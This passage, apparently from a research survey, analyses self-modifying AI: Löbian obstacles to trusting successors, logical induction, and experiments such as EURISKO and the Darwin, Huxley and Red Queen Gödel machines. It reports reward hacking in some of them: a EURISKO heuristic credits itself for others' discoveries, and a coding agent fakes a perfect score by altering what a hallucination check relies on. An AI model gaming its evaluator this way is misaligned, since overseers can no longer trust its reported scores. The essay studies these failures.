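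Gumbau Mezquita objects to the proposal by Melo and colleagues on the grounds that one can check a particular finite machine exhaustively but can't certify a property for all finite machines at once. This limit on certification follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. As with Rice's theorem, designers can avoid the problem by checking only the machines they use. The time an exhaustive check takes is a more serious obstacle. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. A computer that examined a billion of them a second would need about 3 × 10²⁷ years.

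Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a program can pass any finite set of tests at every stage and still be unsafe, because it can behave well on the tested inputs and badly on others. This is a sound warning about testing, but it applies only to checkers that test a program by running it. A checker that reads the program's text can sometimes establish what the program does on every input, as with a program that ignores its input and prints 0.

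For the same reason, a supervisor needn't be as capable as the machine it supervises, although Gumbau Mezquita argues that it must be. The machine can be required to supply a proof with each change, and a small program can check the proof line by line. He lists this arrangement, called proof-carrying code, among the possible safeguards. It rules out any safe change whose proof is too long, but it doesn't need an endless series of supervisors.

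### Gödel's theorems and improvements without proofs

Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a program can check, leaves some true statements unproved. His second theorem shows that one of these is the statement that the system is consistent.

A machine that changes itself only when it has a proof will therefore miss some real improvements. Suppose the puzzle program earns a coin for each solved puzzle, and its owner has promised a million coins for a proof that 0 = 1 from the program's own axioms. The program spends a tenth of its time looking for that proof. If the axioms are consistent, the search will never succeed, and the program would earn more by dropping it. But to prove that the search will never succeed, the program would have to prove that its axioms are consistent, which it cannot do if they are consistent.

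If the program has only a billion steps left to run, it can in principle prove that the search won't succeed in that time by checking every proof the search could reach. This check would take at least as long as the search itself, so the proof would come too late to save any time.

The argument from Gödel therefore shows that a proof-based machine is incomplete, which means it can fail to approve a good change. It doesn't show that the machine would approve a bad change, or that it can't judge itself. Someone could add "these axioms are consistent" as a new axiom, and the program could then drop the search for a contradiction in the old ones. The enlarged system couldn't prove its own consistency, so it would have the same kind of gap.

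#### Dillon's suggestion

Abe Dillon, in *A flaw in the Gödel Machine may provide a formal justification for evolution*, thinks this gap might give trial and error a proper role. He is critical of evolutionary computing and regards evolution as engineering without modelling, analysis or rules of thumb. An engineer designing an aircraft, he says, shouldn't have to consider a fuselage made of peanut butter. But Schmidhuber remarks that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, even with unlimited computing power, and Dillon considers this arbitrary. He proposes that when the machine can't settle whether a change would help, it should copy itself and make the change in only one copy.

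The number of copies could double with each undecided change, so trying ten changes in every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies. The machine can't always tell a change that has no proof from one whose proof it hasn't found yet, so it would have to make copies in both cases. Dillon recognises that the resources needed for copying are a problem but doesn't say how to account for them.

Trials also give a different kind of support from proofs. A copy that stops searching for a contradiction in the axioms will soon be richer than one that continues, and if the axioms are consistent, the trial has favoured the right copy. But a trial would equally favour a copy that dropped a safety check needed once in ten million rounds, at least until that round came. The machine must also still judge the copies by some standard or let survival decide between them.

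A proof-based machine may be able to use trials without giving up proof. Suppose it has 100 rounds left, version A solves 60 puzzles a round, and its axioms give a new version an equal chance of solving 90 or 30 a round. Switching permanently has an expected total of 6,000, the same as staying with A. Trying the new version for one round and then keeping the better one has an expected total of 60 + 99 × 75 = 7,485. The machine can therefore prove that the trial is worthwhile without proving that the new version is better. This approach works for uncertainty about the world, but less well for uncertainty about mathematics, because ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, even if nobody has found the proof.

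### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Löb's theorem, published in 1955, is the most troublesome of the four for a machine that judges itself by proof. Let T be an axiom system of the kind Gödel's theorems cover, and write □P for "T proves P". By the theorem, if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

This follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add "not P" as an axiom. The enlarged system proves "not □P", meaning that T doesn't prove P. If T doesn't prove P, adding "not P" to T can't cause a contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that. Since adding "not P" makes T inconsistent, T must prove P.

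Löb's theorem limits what a reasoner can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Suppose it reasons in a formal theory T that includes basic arithmetic. T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T can also prove S. If T could prove that implication for every statement S, it could prove that 0 = 1.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 how this affects a machine that builds successors. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that an agent "tiles" if it can build slightly better versions of itself that do the same in turn, and that the Löbian obstacle is the agent's inability to trust them. The obstacle arises as follows:

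1. The parent takes an action only if its system T proves that the action is safe.
2. The successor will take an action b only if its own system, T′, proves that b is safe.
3. To build the successor, the parent must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It needs to know that if T′ proves b safe, then b is safe, for every b that the successor might choose.
4. If T′ is the same system as T, then by Löb's theorem T can prove this only if it already proves that every such b is safe, including the harmful ones.

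The parent can complete the proof if T′ is weaker. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on.

| Generation | Proof system | Strongest system in the series that it can trust in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₃ | T₂ |
| 2 | T₂ | T₁ |
| 3 | T₁ | T₀ |
| 4 | T₀ | None |

After three rewrites, the machine can't approve another successor of this kind. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would only delay this, and each generation would be able to prove less than its parent, although the rewrites were meant to make the machine more capable.

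The parent could avoid the problem if it knew exactly what the successor would do. If there were only ten possible actions, it could prove each one safe itself. But a successor cleverer than its parent will do things the parent can't predict. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that trust in a successor has to rest on abstract reasoning about its properties rather than on a forecast of its actions.

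So Löb's theorem defeats a natural design. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work was done, described the result as a failure to justify "even obviously safe rewrites". But the theorem doesn't affect a machine that accepts successors because they pass tests, since that machine never needs to prove that its successor's proofs are right.

#### Trust that is too easy

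Simply letting the machine trust successors that use the same proof system creates another problem, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call the procrastination paradox. An agent has to press a button, but it doesn't matter when. It may put this off if it can prove that the button will be pressed later. On Monday the agent reasons that its Tuesday version will either press the button or put it off, and will put it off only after proving that the button will be pressed later. The agent trusts that what its Tuesday version proves is true, so it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case and does nothing on Monday. The Tuesday version reasons the same way about Wednesday, and no version ever presses the button.

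A good solution must allow enough trust for safe rewrites without allowing this. One of Fallenstein's partial solutions, parametric polymorphism, extends the proof system with a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. If κ is above zero, the agent may accept what its successor proves after replacing κ with κ − 1 in the result. Every generation can then use the same system. For example, if a successor proves that its actions will be safe for κ steps, the agent can conclude that they will be safe for κ − 1 steps. It then adds the present step to get a proof of safety for κ steps.

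If the rule is that someone must press the button within κ steps, the agent can't procrastinate, because κ might be zero and it then couldn't rely on anyone else to press it. But the agent can pass on only guarantees with a time limit, such as "safe for κ more steps", and not "safe forever". In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares treat the wider problem of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself as a necessary part of making self-improving machines safe.

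#### Trust without certainty

According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of its successor's conclusions hasn't proved them, so the theorem doesn't apply.

In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If the system gives φ a probability strictly between a and b, it is certain that it does:

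if a < P(φ) < b, then P( a < P(φ) < b ) = 1.

The system gives up certainty about the exact values of its own probabilities, though it can be certain of them to any number of decimal places. A version of the liar sentence shows why. Let λ be the sentence "the probability of λ is below ½". If its probability were 0.4, the system would be certain that it was below ½ and therefore certain of λ, so the probability would have to be 1. A probability of 0.6 leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent value is exactly ½, and the system can't be certain of that value. No program can calculate all of these probabilities either, because they give every theorem a probability of 1 and every refutable statement a probability of 0.

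Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, replaces these probabilities with ones that a program can calculate. The program treats its probabilities as prices in a betting market and revises them each day so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a program comes to trust its own future judgement. For example, if it assigns a 60 per cent chance to giving a statement a probability above 0.9 next year, it should now assign a probability of at least about 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to both doing so and the statement being true.

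This is close to what a self-modifying machine needs, because it lets the machine rely on a later version that has computed for longer, without knowing what that version will conclude. But the trust is approximate and is guaranteed only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the calculation is far too slow for practical use. The trust also covers only the program's beliefs, so even if a machine can rely completely on its successor's beliefs about arithmetic, the successor's goals may still be a cause for concern.

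#### Trust in a successor's decisions

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of decisions rather than beliefs. One version of an agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

In one of their examples, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks an agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the expected value of being an agent that pays is ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An agent that decides afresh after seeing heads would keep its $10, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent has no such reason because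 it would pay anyway.

Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume a "fair" world, in which the agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour, so rewriting itself to act a certain way can be no better than acting that way. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in one enormous calculation and so does no later reasoning that it would need to trust.

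A more realistic agent makes its decisions one at a time, but it may fail to coordinate them. Suppose it must choose a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its earlier choice. It gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it chooses red and may end up with $5 instead of $10. Demski and colleagues first assume that such problems never arise in order to prove that this agent trusts itself. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", since it nearly amounts to assuming that the agent's decisions are good. They then try weaker assumptions, under which each modification can change only one decision, and describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

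The assumption of a fair world also leaves out efficiency, one of the main reasons for self-modification. A version that made the same decisions with half the computing power would count as no better. These theorems therefore do more to explain why an agent might leave its successors alone than how it could recognise an improved one.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of working notes, examines what happens if one of the weaker assumptions is only approximately true. If the agent's expectations about its later choices are wrong by at most ε, the agent may prefer a self-modification, but by no more than ε. The agent can come to trust itself completely only if this error shrinks to zero as it learns, for every decision that a modification could change.

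## What experiments with self-modifying programs show

Löb's theorem limits machines that accept a successor only after proving that it is safe. Researchers have instead built programs that accept a successor if it does well on tests or if a person likes the results. Experiments with these programs show how much they can improve and how their evaluators fail. The experiments are weaker evidence about whether a machine needs a fixed evaluator, because nearly all of the programs had one.

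### EURISKO and unearned credit

Lenat's EURISKO stored its heuristics as pieces of LISP code that other heuristics could examine and rewrite. Each heuristic had a worth score that rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. At first, heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, including the code that assigned credit for discoveries.

In a 1983 paper, Lenat reported that one new heuristic quickly rose almost to the highest possible worth, although he couldn't see what it was contributing. He found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Suppose a heuristic earns 10 points for each discovery that lists its name, and 20 other heuristics make three discoveries each. Each of the 20 earns 30 points, while a heuristic that adds its name to all 60 discoveries earns 600 without making any itself.

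Lenat found this kind of fault hard to prevent, because a heuristic that can rewrite any code can also rewrite a safeguard. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not modify it. The episode is the most direct experimental support for a fixed top level, since a useless rule ranked highest while the program could modify its own evaluator. But it is one case in one program, and the main evidence for it is Lenat's own account.

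Lenat also reported a fault that corrected itself. A new heuristic began deleting all the heuristics that the program had written, and it deleted itself early on. Selection by survival was enough to remove that heuristic, but it would have favoured the self-crediting rule, because that rule had a higher worth than the rules that did the work.

EURISKO also had a judge outside the program. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Schmidhuber objected in 1987 that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive heuristics. Lenat gave the program only about 40 per cent of the credit for winning the wargame championship.

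### An improver applied to itself

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Eric Zelikman and three colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a standard that the program isn't supposed to change. It starts with an "improver", a short program that takes another program and a utility function, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the version with the highest utility. The improver is a program too, so it can take itself as input.

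STOP chooses between improvers by comparing the average utility of the programs each one produces on a set of tasks. Suppose the original improver produces programs that score 50, 60 and 70 on three tasks, an average of 60, and a rewritten improver produces programs that score 55, 75 and 80, an average of 70. STOP then uses the rewritten improver for the next round. The comparison isn't circular because each improver's score comes from the tasks.

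The language model, the tasks and the utility function stayed the same within each run. With GPT-4, the rewritten improvers also did better on new tasks, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 they became worse on average. A fixed standard therefore didn't guarantee progress, because the model also had to be capable of writing better improvers.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the tasks given to self-modifying systems don't always need the same abilities as self-improvement. Their own machine is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. An agent that gets better at coding should also get better at rewriting its own code, so they expected one test to measure both.

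Each round has five steps:

1. The machine picks a parent from an archive, which at first contains one simple agent.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The machine tests the new agent on coding tasks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise, the machine discards it.

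An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. In a simplified version of this rule, an agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that scores 50 per cent and has four children gets a weight of 10, while one that scores 30 per cent and has no children gets 30. The machine is three times as likely to pick the weaker agent, because its line is less explored.

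The agents could change their tools and ways of working, but not the language model, the tests, the archive or the rule for picking parents. Unlike in natural selection, no line of agents dies out, because the machine keeps every working version.

#### What improved

Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python software. The first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

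On the 50 Polyglot tasks that the machine used to compare and select agents, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent. This gain of 24 points exceeded the 16.5-point gain on the whole benchmark. Part of the larger gain probably came from luck, or from features that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

Much of the improvement carried over to other conditions. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although the machine had never tested it there. The best agent from the Polyglot run gained less on SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5 per cent against the first agent's 20 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 per cent.

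These gains came from practical changes. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, while later agents could view chosen lines and replace a single piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best one.

#### Removing the self-improvement or the archive

To find out whether self-improvement mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent did all the rewriting. New agents could then get better at the tests, but not at making successors. Scores rose early and soon levelled off. This is good evidence that better agents also made better changes, which is a small-scale version of the central claim of recursive self-improvement.

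The researchers also ran the machine without an archive, so that each new agent had to build on the latest working version. One bad change then made later progress harder. With the archive, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. The puzzle program keeps only the higher-scoring version, so it would have rejected both.

#### Scores without the work

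Some variants raised a score without doing the task. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the machine to correct a fault in which the language model wrote out results of tests it had never run. They scored the agents with an automatic check for this fault. One agent got a perfect score by changing something the check relied on, without correcting the fault. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the check's code from the agents, and they found that such cases were more common without this precaution.

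The check stayed fixed, as defenders of a fixed top level recommend. But it used evidence that the agents' own code produced, so protecting the evaluator didn't stop an agent from affecting its own score. A person could still find the problem by reading the agent's changes, which is how Zhang and colleagues recognised that the perfect score was false.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a high coding score will have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, using that machine and a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent. They let each search finish, then compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants.

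For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation between an agent's own score and its best descendant's score was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For the Self-Improving Coding Agent, it was 0.44 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.27 on Polyglot. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring these correlations shows that an agent's own score accounted for only about 8 to 20 per cent of the variation in its best descendant's score.

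A good score only weakly predicts good descendants. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because the Darwin Gödel Machine tends to select high scorers as parents, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation. Even so, this is a serious problem for any machine that selects its successors by their current scores.

#### Scoring a whole line of descent

Wang, Piękos and colleagues proposed rating an agent by its clade, which is the biologists' term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. They defined the clade metaproductivity of an agent a as

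CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], with the maximum taken over every a′ in the clade of a when the search ends.

U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves, and E is the average over the ways the search might go. Nobody can know this value during the search, so the machine estimates it by pooling the test results of the clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in the clade ÷ all tests taken in the clade.

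Suppose that agent X passed 12 of 20 tests, and its two children passed 5 and 4 of 20. Agent Y passed 8 of 20, and its children passed 12 and 13 of 20. X's own score is higher, at 60 per cent against 40, but the estimate includes the children's tests and is higher for Y, at 33 of 60 (55 per cent) against 21 of 60 (35 per cent). The machine will usually choose Y as the next parent, but it chooses partly at random so that agents with few test results still get a chance.

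The estimate is an average, although the definition uses a maximum. To bring the average closer to the maximum, the machine runs more tests on agents that are doing well, which gives their results more weight. The estimate correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. For these correlations, Wang, Piękos and colleagues left out the results most directly connected with that descendant, because the estimate would otherwise have included part of what it was meant to predict.

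This partly answers Wallace's objection that testing a program's ability to make successors never ends, because the machine uses only the descendants it already has as a sample. In Harris's model, long-run success depends on the growth of the whole line, which is a reason to expect this method to work better than comparing single programs.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also proved that a machine which knew the exact value of CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's test score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs take no resources and that every change takes the same amount. It therefore concerns how to search for a high score, and assumes that the score measures what people want.

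#### Results

Wang, Piękos and colleagues started the three machines with the same agent, which solved 40 per cent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and gave each machine the same number of tests. The Self-Improving Coding Agent reached 50 per cent (30 tasks), the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 per cent (32) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7 per cent (34). The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks and could easily be luck. The order was the same on Polyglot, with scores of 25.4, 27.1 and 30.5 per cent.

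The savings in processor time were much larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 hours on Polyglot, compared with 2,385. Some of the savings came from running tests and making new agents at the same time, rather than from choosing better parents.

A longer run on all 500 SWE-bench tasks raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues then tried the best agent on SWE-bench Lite, leaving out the tasks used in the search. It solved 40.1 per cent of the rest, compared with 34.8 for the first agent and 39.6 for SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, with the same language model. Its lead over SWE-agent was about one task in 207. The machine had matched human designers, but only at designing the software around a language model. The model and the tests stayed fixed, as in the Darwin Gödel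 Machine.

### Changing the procedure for making changes

A coding agent can rewrite itself with the same skills it uses for its tasks. An agent that reviews scientific papers can't, because being good at reviewing doesn't make it good at programming. Hyperagents (Jenny Zhang and others, 2026) therefore combines two agents in one program. One does the tasks, and the other, called the meta-agent, makes the changes.

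The meta-agent can edit all of this code, including its own. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes this as making the modification procedure itself editable, which extends what the Darwin Gödel Machine could do. In the puzzle program, the modifier would be able to rewrite itself and the solver, but not the scorer.

One Hyperagents test was to design reward functions, the rules that score a learning program's performance. The search scored each design by how well a four-legged robot learned to walk forward with it. The final test was whether the robot could learn to jump, which the search had not used. For *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) later ran five searches on this task with a fixed evaluator, and robots learned to jump in three of them. They reported that their results matched those of Hyperagents.

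Hyperagents is evidence that the procedure for making changes doesn't have to be one of the lower layers that Wallace thought must stay the same. But the language model and the evaluation were still fixed, so it doesn't refute his general claim.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Iacob and colleagues also let the evaluators change. They named their machine after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, according to which each species has to keep adapting because its competitors are adapting too. An evolving evaluator is most useful for work that, unlike code, can't be tested by running it, such as a scientific paper.

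The machine keeps task agents, evaluators and a meta-agent in shared code, and divides the search into periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one evaluator stays frozen and marks the work of all the task agents.
2. Meanwhile, the meta-agent develops rival evaluators, and the machine tests them on examples with known answers.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over only if it has done better on this test than the present evaluator. If they tie, the present one stays.
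4. The machine deletes every mark that depended on the old evaluator, but it keeps results from other sources, such as tests that ran the code.

The known answers come from outside the machine. For paper reviewers, they are real decisions to accept or reject papers. For graders of mathematical proofs, they are marks that people gave to solutions of International Mathematical Olympiad problems. For code reviewers, they are code changes that people or tests had already accepted or rejected.

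The machine compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, so that it doesn't promote one that was only lucky on its first few examples. Suppose the estimate is the level that an evaluator's true accuracy has a 95 per cent chance of exceeding, given its results so far. The estimate would then be about 64 per cent for an evaluator that got 9 of 10 examples right and about 80 per cent for one that got 45 of 50 right, although both were right 90 per cent of the time.

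Promotion can still make the evaluator slightly worse. Iacob and colleagues proved that if every estimate is within η of the true accuracy, a new evaluator is at most 2η less accurate than the old one. If the estimates are within 3 percentage points, for example, a promotion could lower accuracy by up to 6 points. But the known answers don't change with the evaluators, so checking against them would have revealed the gradual drift of the three puzzle scorers.

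#### Comparison with fixed evaluators

Iacob and colleagues compared their machine with one that combined Hyperagents and the Huxley-Gödel search but kept its evaluators frozen. One of their benchmarks, DeepSWE, consists of long programming tasks.

| Task and measure | Frozen evaluators | Evolving evaluators | Final judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, new tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% | Tests that run the code |
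| Polyglot, new tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% | Tests that run the code |
| Papers accepted | 21.8% | 38.8% at about equal cost, 40.5% at best | Four AI reviewers |
| Proofs, average mark out of 7 | 3.73 | 3.73 early in the search, 4.33 at best | Three AI graders |

The coding results are the most convincing, because the final scoring doesn't depend on anybody's opinion, but they may rest on few tasks. The DeepSWE scores that Iacob and colleagues give for both machines' agents are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test of 28 tasks. If so, the difference between 75.0 and 82.1 per cent is only two tasks, 23 solved instead of 21.

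The paper-writing results depend heavily on the reviewer. One AI reviewer accepted 1 per cent of the papers by the writer from the machine with frozen evaluators, while another accepted 64 per cent. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen machine. Without that reviewer, the average acceptance rates are about 26 per cent for the frozen evaluators and 42 per cent for the evolving ones at about equal cost, so most of the advantage remains. No human reviewer read the papers, so the experiment shows that the new writer was better at getting papers past AI reviewers, but not whether its papers were better.

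On proofs, Iacob and colleagues also tested a program that people had designed for the Olympiad. It averaged 4.07, less than the best evolved program's 4.33. Without the evolved grader on the panel, the human-designed program scored slightly higher, 4.08 against 4.03. It also earned full marks more often, on 55 per cent of proofs against 48.3 per cent.

In another experiment, Iacob and colleagues changed the tasks instead of the evaluators. They returned to the reward functions for the walking robot and put larger and larger obstacles in its path as the search went on. Robots then learned to jump in all five searches, and the average score rose from 0.306 to 0.365. A standard that changes during a search can therefore be useful, although people had planned this change in advance.

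#### When agreement with people was not enough

Accuracy on the known answers didn't guarantee a good reviewer. The best reviewer from the machine with frozen evaluators accepted papers by AI writers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate for papers by people. To correct this, when a new reviewer replaced an old one, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI papers that the old one had accepted. They rewarded later reviewers for rejecting these papers as well as for matching the human decisions.

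The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 per cent of the AI papers and 32 per cent of the human ones. Its accuracy on the human decisions was 80 per cent, lower than the lenient reviewer's. Human reviewers had found half of the human papers in the collection acceptable, so the new reviewer was too strict with human papers as well as AI ones. Whether it was better depends on how one weighs equal treatment against accuracy, and Iacob and colleagues made that choice when they added the reward.

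In the experiment, the programs being evaluated also helped to correct their evaluator. The writer programs' papers exposed a weakness in one reviewer, and the machine used those papers to select the next reviewer. This is some of the mutual revision that Neurath's ship illustrates. It worked only because people assumed the AI papers should be rejected, and the machine had no way to check that judgement.

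An evaluator that shares code with the program it judges may also share its mistakes. Two of the three puzzle scorers shared mistakes after the modifier copied code between them. In the DeepSWE search, 83 per cent of the accepted changes altered code that both the coder and the code reviewer used, and on Polyglot 90 per cent did. Iacob and colleagues see this as an advantage, because one change can improve both agents. The known answers protect against shared mistakes only if those mistakes appear in the examples.

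### Comparisons on an equal budget

All of the Gödel machines tested so far leave the language model unchanged and rewrite the software around it, which engineers call a harness. The harness includes the instructions, tools, memory and checks that the model uses. Searching for a better harness involves running the model many times, so a simpler method must get the same number of runs for the comparison to be fair.

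The simplest such method is to try each task several times. If a model solves a task 40 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent, even though the model hasn't improved. Researchers call methods like this test-time scaling, because they use more computation when the model is answering.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer. Each method was limited to five rounds. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved for three language models. In the last column, the methods could use automatic tests, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

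| Method | Without automatic tests | With automatic tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Repeated revision of one solution | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Evolving one harness for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Adapting the harness to each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Neither way of changing the harness beat the best simple method. Without automatic tests, the evolved harness did slightly worse than the original, probably because the model could learn only from its own evaluations of its work. With tests, most of the gain came from making several attempts. A single attempt with the evolved harness solved 69.7 per cent of the tasks, only about two percentage points more than the original.

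An evolved harness could have an advantage over repeated attempts because it can be reused on new tasks without another search. To test this, Wang, Zhu and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version and tested it on the remaining 34. The original and evolved harnesses both averaged 63.2 per cent, so at least on this benchmark, the search produced no improvement that carried over to new tasks.

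The result was different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which a model has to work out the rules by playing. With Claude Opus 4.8, adapting the harness to each game gave an average score of 77.5, compared with 43.3 for repeated revision on the same budget. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. The models wrote themselves useful tools, such as one that compared successive pictures of the game. On a separate group of games, the gains were smaller, at 13 per cent with Claude and 8.5 per cent with GPT-5.4.

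Wang, Zhu and colleagues think that the games left more room for improvement and gave more detailed feedback. Their explanation seems plausible and fits the poor result without automatic tests. Both suggest that a program needs good evidence from outside itself to improve its own design. But the successful method adapted a separate harness to each game, so the experiment doesn't show that the method produced a better agent in general.

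#### What this means for the Gödel machines

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested a different method of harness evolution, so their results don't directly overturn those of the Gödel machines. But they do raise the question of how much of those machines' gains came from making more attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents learned to make several attempts and choose the best, which is itself test-time scaling. Zhang and colleagues compared these agents with agents from weaker versions of the search and with agents designed by people, but not with the first agent making the same number of attempts.

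The Red Queen results allow a rough comparison between evolving an agent and letting its language model reason for longer. With the model, GPT-6 Astra, set to reason only a little, the evolved agent passed 82.1 per cent of the DeepSWE tasks and a basic harness passed 68.8 per cent. With the model set to reason at length, the basic harness passed 83.0 per cent, so more reasoning helped about as much as the whole search. The evolved agent passed 85.7 per cent with more reasoning, a lead of 2.7 percentage points.

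*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) proposes dividing such gains into three parts: overfitting, which is improvement specific to the tasks used in the search; test-time scaling; and a remainder, which is the most that could be general improvement. In many of the settings it examines, overfitting or test-time scaling accounts for a large share of the gain.

It also finds that testing on new tasks isn't enough by itself. For example, a harness that always makes five attempts will probably do well on new tasks too, but it costs five times as much to run. It is an improvement if "better" means "solves more tasks", but it may not be if "better" means "solves more tasks for the same money", and no score can determine which definition to use.

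### How the results bear on the four views

The experiments best support the view that a machine needs a fixed top level. STOP, the Gödel machines and Hyperagents all relied on a final standard that the program could not replace, and EURISKO's evaluator failed when the program's rules could exploit it. But none of the experiments ran the same machine with and without a protected final standard, so they show that fixed standards can work, not that a machine needs one.

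The results also suggest that less has to stay fixed than Wallace thought. Hyperagents could change its procedure for making changes, and the Red Queen machine could replace the evaluators that guided its search. Both still improved. The fixed parts of the Red Queen machine were the language model, the known answers, and the program that ran the search and decided promotions.

The Red Queen machine is also the best evidence for letting standards revise one another, though the revision was mostly in one direction. The machine could remove evaluators that did badly against known answers, but it had no way to correct those answers if they were wrong. If the human decisions about papers were biased, the machine would have promoted reviewers with the same bias. Only Iacob and colleagues could correct that, as they did when they added the reward for rejecting AI papers.

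The experiments provide little evidence for or against the view that a machine can judge every change by its present goals. None of the agents decided whether to keep its goal by predicting what a successor with a different goal would do. A program outside the agents made the final choice based on their scores. The experiments therefore did not test Everitt and colleagues' theorem about goal preservation or Tětek and colleagues' finding that small mistakes can grow.

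The archives support one idea from evolution, that a low-scoring version may have valuable descendants. But survival was never the standard, because people programmed the archives to keep versions and gave more chances to reproduce to those that did well on tests people had chosen.

No experiment let a machine replace its final standard and then checked whether the new standard was better, using evidence the machine couldn't influence. Such a test would need something like a group of machines that start with a flawed standard, which only some of them can change. The people running it would have to hide a better measure from all the machines and see whether those that could change their standard came closer to it than the others. They would still have to decide what the better measure was.

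## What a fixed top level implies for recursive self-improvement

In nearly all of these experiments, programs improved while people kept control of the final standard. If every self-improving machine needs such a fixed part, that part might also limit how good the machine can become.

Fixed code can limit a machine's speed. By Amdahl's law, if the part that never changes takes up 1 per cent of the running time, the whole machine can become at most 100 times faster, even if everything else becomes infinitely fast. The machine can avoid this limit by installing faster code that applies the same standard.

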